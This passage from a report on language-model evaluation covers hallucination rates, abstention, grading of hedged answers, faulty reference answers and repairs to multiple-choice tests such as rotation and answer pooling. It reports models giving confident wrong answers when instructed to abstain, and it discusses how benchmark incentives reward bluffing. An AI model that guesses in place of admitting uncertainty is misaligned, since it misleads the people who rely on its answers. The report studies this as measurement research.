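By 2025 models differed widely in how often they abstained. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9 percent of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more of the full set correctly (55.3 against 19.2 percent), but both models were right on a little over half of the questions they attempted. Models with similar F-scores can also differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly. Of two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini scored 24.6 and o4-mini 23.4, but GPT-5 Mini gave wrong answers to about 23 percent of the questions and o4-mini to more than 73 percent.

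Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent tests of AI models, built a benchmark around the problem of guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version, which had 6,000 short-answer questions on subjects such as law, medicine and software. The prompt tells the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A grader sorts the responses into four groups. If the reference answer is 24.8, for example, then "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect and "I'm not certain" is not attempted.

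The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. The benchmark's second measure is the hallucination rate, which shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in 2025, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39 percent, but its hallucination rate was 81 percent, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones despite the instruction to abstain.

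Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026 the company released a new version with 3,000 questions that leaves out those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, 4 percent. OpenAI's models guess much more often. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, the hallucination rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort.

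The figure of 59 percent is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra did not get right. On the other 41 percent of those questions, it abstained or gave a partial answer. The figure doesn't mean that most of the model's answers were wrong, and its accuracy was the second highest of all models.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its rate is 50 percent, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it abstained on, it still has 20 wrong answers, but out of 30 such questions, so its rate rises to 67 percent.

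As with the 2024 reversal, which of these newer models leads depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy when the new version came out, 68 percent, and a main score of 46, so it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore leads if there is no penalty, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads if the penalty is more than about half a point per wrong answer.

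### Do the tests teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong lead models to keep guessing. Developers tune their models to do well on these benchmarks, where a model that admits uncertainty will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in exams, except that students later learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, while language models are always judged by exam-like tests. They argue that a few tests for made-up answers can't outweigh dozens of others that reward guessing, so they want the leading benchmarks to change their scoring.

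Their proof covers only the best strategy for a test-taker. It does not show that developers' pursuit of benchmark scores causes the guessing, and they report no experiment on this. Developers seem to have a good deal of freedom over how much their models guess. The leading companies all face much the same benchmarks, yet hallucination rates in the autumn of 2026 ranged from 4 to well over 50 percent. A developer can also cut guessing sharply and quickly without giving up right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy had risen by 4 points.

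At least one prominent ranking now penalizes guessing. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines many tests into one number. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent of the total and avoiding wrong answers for another 5 percent, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### Hedged answers and lists of candidates

On a multiple-choice test a model normally has to name one letter. In a free answer it can express doubt, name several candidates or stay vague, and the grader must decide whether that counts as an attempt. SimpleQA's grading instructions use the names of Barack Obama's daughters, Malia and Sasha, to illustrate the rules. Haas and colleagues changed some of these rules for SimpleQA Verified:

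| Response | SimpleQA (2024) | SimpleQA Verified (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both names but adds that it isn't sure | Correct | Correct |
| Gives only "Malia" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Gives "Malia" and admits to not knowing the other name | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Offers three possible pairs, one of them right, without choosing | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Offers several pairs, then settles on the right one | Incorrect, by the general rule on contradictions | Correct |

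Expressing doubt does not by itself lower a model's score under either set of rules. It even helps when a model gives only one of the names, because marking the answer as incomplete makes it count as an abstention instead of a wrong answer. Vague numbers are graded similarly. If the reference answer is 120,000, then "100,000" is incorrect but "around 100,000" counts as not attempted.

Haas and colleagues found the unclear cases by having the original grader mark each response ten times, with settings that let its verdicts vary, and then reading the responses whose verdicts varied most. When asked for a Colombian footballer's full name, one model replied that it could not find such a player and listed possible reasons. The grader sometimes marked responses like this as wrong answers and sometimes as abstentions.

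The new rule on lists is meant to stop a model from gaining by naming many candidates in the hope that one is right. But it also reduces the penalty for such lists. A list that doesn't settle on one answer used to count as wrong and now counts as an abstention, which lowers the F-score less. Under plain accuracy the change makes no difference, because both score zero.

Other graders give partial credit for lists of possible answers. FactForm, Feng and colleagues' method that looks up facts before grading, starts a response with several candidates at 0.25 and a response without an answer at 0. An unsure model would therefore score higher by listing candidates than by abstaining. Feng and colleagues designed the scale to label answers for their study of confidence, where this incentive matters less than it would in a public ranking.

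### Right answers from faulty working

A right answer to a hard problem could be a lucky guess, and the answer alone doesn't show whether it was. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, checked the working behind answers to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They kept only multi-step questions without pictures or answer options, and had 79 left after removing unclear ones. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once, in numbered steps, which produced 237 solutions.

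Physicists read 174 of the solutions and recorded whether the final answer was right and the first false step, if any. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, and GPT-5.5 challenged its judgements. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

The final answer was right in 154 solutions, or 65 percent, and 24 of these contained at least one false step. Eight of the errors were in attempts that the model abandoned or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the answer. Only two of the 154 right answers, or 1.3 percent, rested on a failed argument. One question asked in part whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down", which happened to be true of the frequency as well.

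With only two cases, the true share of lucky answers could be as high as about 5 percent. It could also be higher because the labels were hard to assign. The physicists and the AI models agreed only 79 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the annotators could see the reference answers, which makes a subtle error behind a right answer easier to miss. GPT-5.5 also helped judge solutions that it had partly written. Even so, lucky answers seem rare on problems of this kind. The study leaves out questions that only require recalling a fact, where a guess is harder to detect because there is no working to check.

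Answer matching would accept both lucky answers because it compares only the conclusion with the reference. Having a model read the whole solution solves only part of the problem. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the solutions, with and without the reference answer. When the final answer was wrong, the share of flawed solutions they caught was 30 points higher with the reference. When the final answer was right but the working contained an error, the share was 8 points lower with the reference, a difference that could be due to chance. The models seem to have used the reference mainly to check the conclusion.

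### Wrong reference answers

In the same study, Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the benchmark's questions and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. They reported these to the organisers and used corrected answers in their own work. A test-taker who solved all 99 problems correctly would have scored about 84 percent against the original answers.

A wrong reference can also mislead a model that reads the working. In a further test, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models solutions with a wrong final answer and used that same answer as the reference. The models reported an error 66 points less often than with the true reference, and 39 points less often than with no reference.

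Penalties for wrong answers make faulty reference answers do more damage, because a right answer that the grader rejects loses the point and also incurs the penalty. On 100 questions with 16 wrong references, a perfect physicist would score 84 without a penalty and 68 with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 9, the score would be −60, below the 0 for abstaining on every question. A test that requires 90 percent confidence therefore makes sense only if the grader accepts more than 90 percent of right answers.

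Ordinary grading errors shift the confidence threshold in the same way. If the grader rejects a share $n$ of right answers and accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones, answering pays only when

$$q(1 - n) + (1 - q)f > \frac{p}{1 + p}$$

The grader of the Korean fire-safety benchmark marks 15 percent of correct answers wrong ($n$) and 3.2 percent of wrong answers correct ($f$). With a penalty of 1 point, answering is therefore worthwhile only above 57 percent confidence, compared with 50 percent for an error-free grader. Without a penalty, even an answer that is certainly wrong has an expected score of 0.032 points, more than an abstention earns.

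## Can multiple choice be repaired instead?

Some researchers would rather fix multiple choice than give it up, because a program can mark it exactly and at almost no cost. They have changed the number of options, how they are presented, and how answers are scored. Most of these changes make blind guessing less useful, and some also make it harder to gain from ruling options out.

### Why keep the format?

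In their 2025 position paper, Balepur and colleagues argue against abandoning multiple choice. The main alternative they discuss is to give models typical user requests and have people or other models judge the responses. They object that this is hard to extend to every subject multiple choice covers, that the scores are subjective and hard to reproduce, and that developers can easily game them. They recommend short-answer questions for much of what multiple choice now tests, but want to keep well-made multiple-choice questions for reading comprehension, checking facts and comparing answers.

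In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (September 2026), Mohamed Eltahir and colleagues argue that a repair that reuses existing questions and answer keys saves the effort of writing new ones. When models get close to full marks, benchmark designers usually write harder questions. That is slow and has to be repeated for every benchmark, and the new questions can leak into training data too.

Marking is exact only if the model names an option clearly. In *MMBench*, a set of about 3,000 multiple-choice questions on pictures, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) found that a simple program could read a choice from only 65 percent of responses from the model VisualGLM. When they had GPT-4 work out which option the other responses meant, VisualGLM's measured accuracy rose from 39.9 to 63.1 percent. On about 420 hard-to-read responses from various models, GPT-4 picked the same option as human readers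 91.5 percent of the time. Multiple-choice tests can therefore also need a language model to read the responses, although matching a response to one of four options is a narrower task than judging a free answer.

### Ten options instead of four

Going from four options to ten lowers the chance of a correct blind guess from 25 to 10 percent, so luck adds less noise. By the formula in the section on blind guessing, distinguishing a model that knows 10 percent of the answers from one that knows 20 percent takes about 169 ten-option questions, compared with 314 four-option questions and 96 questions with no guessing.

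The extra options help less against a model that uses clues in them. Raman and colleagues showed models the options from MMLU and MMLU-Pro without the questions. After correction for chance, most models scored lower with MMLU-Pro's ten options than with MMLU's four, but nearly all still beat chance. Reasoning models scored higher with ten options than other models did with four. The added distractors also introduced new flaws, as described earlier.

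MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, did not stay hard for long either. In Eltahir and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.8 percent on it without reasoning before answering.

### Right in every order

MMBench introduced another repair, called CircularEval. The model answers the same question once for each option, and each time the options move up one place, with the first going to the end. It gets the point only if it is right every time. In one example with four options, a model counting the apples in a picture answers correctly in three of the four orders and gets no credit.

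A model that picks a letter at random each time has a one in four chance of being right in each rotation, so it passes all four with probability $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256 (about 0.4 percent). A model that always answers A never passes, because the right answer is in first place only once. But the 0.4 percent figure assumes that the guesses are independent. A model that guesses by content, for example by picking the odd one out, will choose the same option in every order. If its rule is no better than chance, it will still pass all four rotations a quarter of the time.

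Rotation takes fewer than four times as many queries as an ordinary test, because testers can stop at the first wrong answer. A blind guesser needs 1.33 queries per question on average. A model that knows the answer needs all four, so the best models take the most queries to test.

The effect on scores can be large. On MMBench, OpenFlamingo v2, a weak early model, fell from 36.7 to 2.6 percent. GPT-4v fell from 85.1 to 74.3 percent, which put it behind InternLM-XComposer2, which fell from 83.8 to 79.1. Liu and colleagues estimate that GPT-4v lost about two points to refusals, most of them on questions about who was in a picture, since one refusal in four attempts is enough to fail a question.

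Rotation also penalises inconsistency in models that aren't guessing. In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026), accuracy on 3,000 questions about videos was 56.0 percent with a single option order and 34.0 percent when the answer had to be right in every rotation. If all the questions had four options, guessing would explain about 15 of the 22 points. The rest would come from questions that models answered correctly more often than chance, but not every time. The researchers regard the whole gap as a measure of robustness, not capability.

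Passing all the rotations doesn't guarantee a stable answer either, because they cover only four of the 24 possible orders of four options. According to *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), about one in ten of the questions that got the same answer in all four rotations got a different answer in at least one order from another balanced set of four.

If the aim is only to rank models, the extra runs may not be worthwhile. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) compared three sizes of GPT-5 on questions about space and position. On one benchmark, MMSI, rotating the answer options lowered the largest model's score from 41.9 to 26.1 percent and the smallest's from 31.3 to 9.8. The models' ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks, and the researchers concluded that a single run is enough for a fair comparison.

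### Reasoning before seeing the options

Rotation leaves the options in view while the model works, so the model can still test each one against the question. Raman and colleagues' answer-then-pick design, described earlier, prevents this by having the model solve the question before it sees the options, then name a letter at once. The chance level stays at 25 percent, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess a letter. Raman and colleagues conclude in the revised version of their paper that multiple choice remains a good guide to free-answer performance as long as models reason only before they see the options.

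This design separates solving from choosing only if the model can pick a letter without reasoning again, which most reasoning models can't do. They can examine the options at length in the second step.

The design also brings back two problems of short-answer tests: the questions must make sense without their options, and the free answer must be matched to the reference. The tested model does this matching when it picks a letter, and in Raman and colleagues' tests it often made mistakes. They therefore advise reporting the reasoning and selection scores separately.

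### Pooling the options of several questions

Eltahir and colleagues make elimination harder by reusing other questions' options as extra wrong answers. If an article comes with five questions, each with four options, answer pooling puts all 20 options into one shuffled list. The model has to match each question to its answer, using each option at most once. Testers don't have to write anything new or change the answer key.

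A group needs $N$ questions that share a context, such as an article, a video or a school subject. If two options are identical, they are merged, which leaves a pool of $M$ options. The model earns a score for each question and another for getting the whole group right. A model that assigns answers at random gets the whole group right with probability

$$\frac{(M - N)!}{M!}$$

For five questions and 20 options, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is $15!/20!$, or $1/(20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17 \times 16)$, because the first question has 20 possible answers, the second has 19 left, and so on. That is 1 in 1,860,480, compared with $(1/4)^5$, or 1 in 1,024, for five ordinary four-option questions.

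These figures assume a guesser who ignores the questions. A model that reads them can often tell which options belong together. For example, a name can't be the answer to a question about why a captain changed course. In the tests, each model chose one of the question's own four options between 82 and 97 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random choice. A model that can sort the options this way again has a one in four chance of guessing each answer, so the practical floor is higher than the formula gives.

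#### What pooling took away

Eltahir and colleagues converted eight benchmarks and tested 18 models, which answered with little or no reasoning. Every model scored lower with pooled options on every benchmark. The table gives results for six models on 300 groups of five questions from QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles. The researchers first removed the questions that models could answer without the article. The last column is a control in which a correct answer from another group replaces every wrong option.

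| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Loss in points | Unrelated wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 78.7% | 9.0 | 93.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 11.7 | 91.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 14.8 | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 | 76.1% |

The 11 models in this test lost between 3 and 24 points out of 100. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 25 to 46 points. The models' ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but GPT-OSS 120B dropped from 3.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 12B to 2.1 points behind it.

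Eltahir and colleagues call the loss "elimination credit", the points that models had earned by ruling out a question's own distractors. They reason that a model that recognises the right answer will still find it in a longer list, so only a model that relied on elimination should lose points.

A long list might also be harder to handle in itself. The control tested this by keeping the prompt and the number of options the same but making the options unrelated. Every text model scored at least as high as in ordinary multiple choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 98.5 percent of the control questions right, so list length can't explain much of its loss. The control is less conclusive for weak models, because unrelated options are easier to reject, which could hide some difficulty with the format. Qwen2.5-7B still got 24 percent of the control questions wrong.

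Some of the loss comes from questions that pooling made ambiguous. Three models checked each pool for a second option that also answered a question, and at least two of them found one for 7.5 percent of the QuALITY questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash got every answer right in 64.3 percent of the groups with ordinary multiple choice and 52.0 percent with pooling. In groups with no flagged questions, the pooled figure was 56.2 percent, so ambiguity may explain about 4 of the 12 points. The smallest loss, 3.2 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, is barely larger than the 3-point variation the researchers saw when they rebuilt the pools.

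Larger groups make the same questions even harder. When Eltahir and colleagues went from three to six questions per group, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B answered perfectly fell from 35 to 9 percent, while its accuracy per question fell only from 70 to 64 percent. The five models in this test ranked in the same order at every group size. But pooling requires several questions about the same context, which many benchmarks lack.

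#### When the answer is missing

Pooling can also test whether models guess when they should abstain, and the responses can be graded without a language model. Eltahir and colleagues removed the right answers to two of the five questions in each QuALITY group and told the models to write "none" where the answer was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose an option for 17 percent of the questions without an answer. Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights did so for 87 to 100 percent.

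Accuracy did not predict how often a model answered unanswerable questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both got about 75 percent of the answerable questions right, but they answered 28 and 70 percent of the unanswerable ones. When the test was ordinary multiple choice with "none of these" printed as an option, the models wrongly answered only 10 to 56 percent of the same unanswerable questions. But with this option, ten of the 11 models also wrongly chose "none" more often when the right answer was listed. A model's abstention rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the test format.

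### Changing how answers earn points

Schools have tried many scoring schemes that give more information than a count of right answers. In *Check The Scoreboard* (August 2026), Nishant Balepur and colleagues tested six of them on 31 language models, using 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each scheme's ranking of the models on ARC and their ranking by ordinary accuracy, where 1 means the same order. In the rules, $n$ is the number of options.

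| Scheme | What the model does | Points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative marking | Picks an option or abstains | 1 if right, $-1/(n-1)$ if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
| Confidence marking | Picks an option and states low, medium or high confidence | 1, 2 or 3 if right; 0, −2 or −6 if wrong | 0.95 |
| Elimination | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | Share of distractors listed, or 0 if the right answer is on the list | 0.80 |
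| Elimination with negative marking | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | $1/(n-1)$ for each distractor listed, −1 for listing the right answer | 0.80 |
| Point allocation | Gives each option a probability | Based on the Brier score | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | Tries again after each wrong answer | 1 for the first try, falling in equal steps to 0 for the last | 0.86 |

Negative marking sets the penalty so that a blind guess earns nothing on average. With four options, a guesser gains 1 point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point the rest of the time. The deduction is the same as in the old correction for guessing, but here the prompt states it in advance and the model can abstain.

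The penalty is too small to discourage most guesses. By the threshold formula in the previous section, answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above $1/n$. A model that can rule out just one of four options has a one in three chance of being right, so it should still guess. If no model abstains, negative marking ranks the models in the same order as accuracy does, which helps to explain the correlation of 0.94.

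Rewording the instructions of the ordinary test also changed the ranking slightly, giving a correlation of 0.93. Negative marking and confidence marking changed the ranking no more than this rewording did, but the two elimination schemes, point allocation, and answering until correct changed it more.

Some of those shifts probably have little to do with knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 88.5 percent on the ARC questions in the ordinary test to 0 under point allocation, and GLM-4.6 fell from 96.6 to 48.3 percent. A model that knows most of the answers should not score so low, so these models probably failed to give their probabilities in the required form.

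Two of the schemes also reward blind guessing more than ordinary scoring does. On a four-option question, a model that eliminates two options at random keeps the right answer half the time and then earns two thirds of a point, for an average of 33 percent. Answering until correct gives a blind guesser an average of 50 percent, because even a correct third try earns a third of a point. The first scheme measures partial knowledge and the second measures the ability to recover from a mistake, rather than resistance to guessing.

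Answering until correct nevertheless agreed best with LLM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between their responses. In a follow-up on ARC with some of the models, its correlation with that ranking was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for ordinary accuracy. But on SuperGPQA, the method raised the median number of tokens that models read from about 1,600 to 45,700 and more than tripled the number they wrote.

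### What the repairs leave out

People who favour open answers object that all these repairs still show the model the right answer, except where testers remove it on purpose. The model has to recognise the answer among more options, in several orders or under a stricter scoring rule, but it never has to produce an answer that is scored on its own. Chandak and colleagues argue that choosing from a list is a different task from answering, so a better list can't make the two equivalent. Eltahir and colleagues, for example, designed pooling so that a model that recognises the right answers loses nothing. They compared pooled scores only with ordinary multiple choice, so their results don't show how close pooling comes to a test without options.

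Having the model reason first comes closest to answering the objection, because it must write its own answer before it sees the options. But a model that writes a wrong answer can still score by picking the right option. In a position paper, Balepur and colleagues suggest another compromise, where the model picks an option and explains why it is right. The choice is still easy to mark, but a person or a language model has to judge the explanation, so the grading problem returns.

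Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting a multiple-choice score alongside the open-answer score. Their study did not test attempts to fool the language model that grades open answers, and they expect developers to optimise for whatever test people use. A program that compares letters is much harder to fool, so a model that does well only when a language model grades it would raise suspicion.

As a rough guide, the know-or-guess formula implies that a model that gets 60 percent of the answers right without options should score about 70 percent with four options, even if it guesses blindly on the rest. A score of only 62 percent with options would suggest that the matcher had accepted wrong answers in the test without options. It would not prove this, because distractors can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly without them, as happened to some small models in Raman and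 colleagues' tests.
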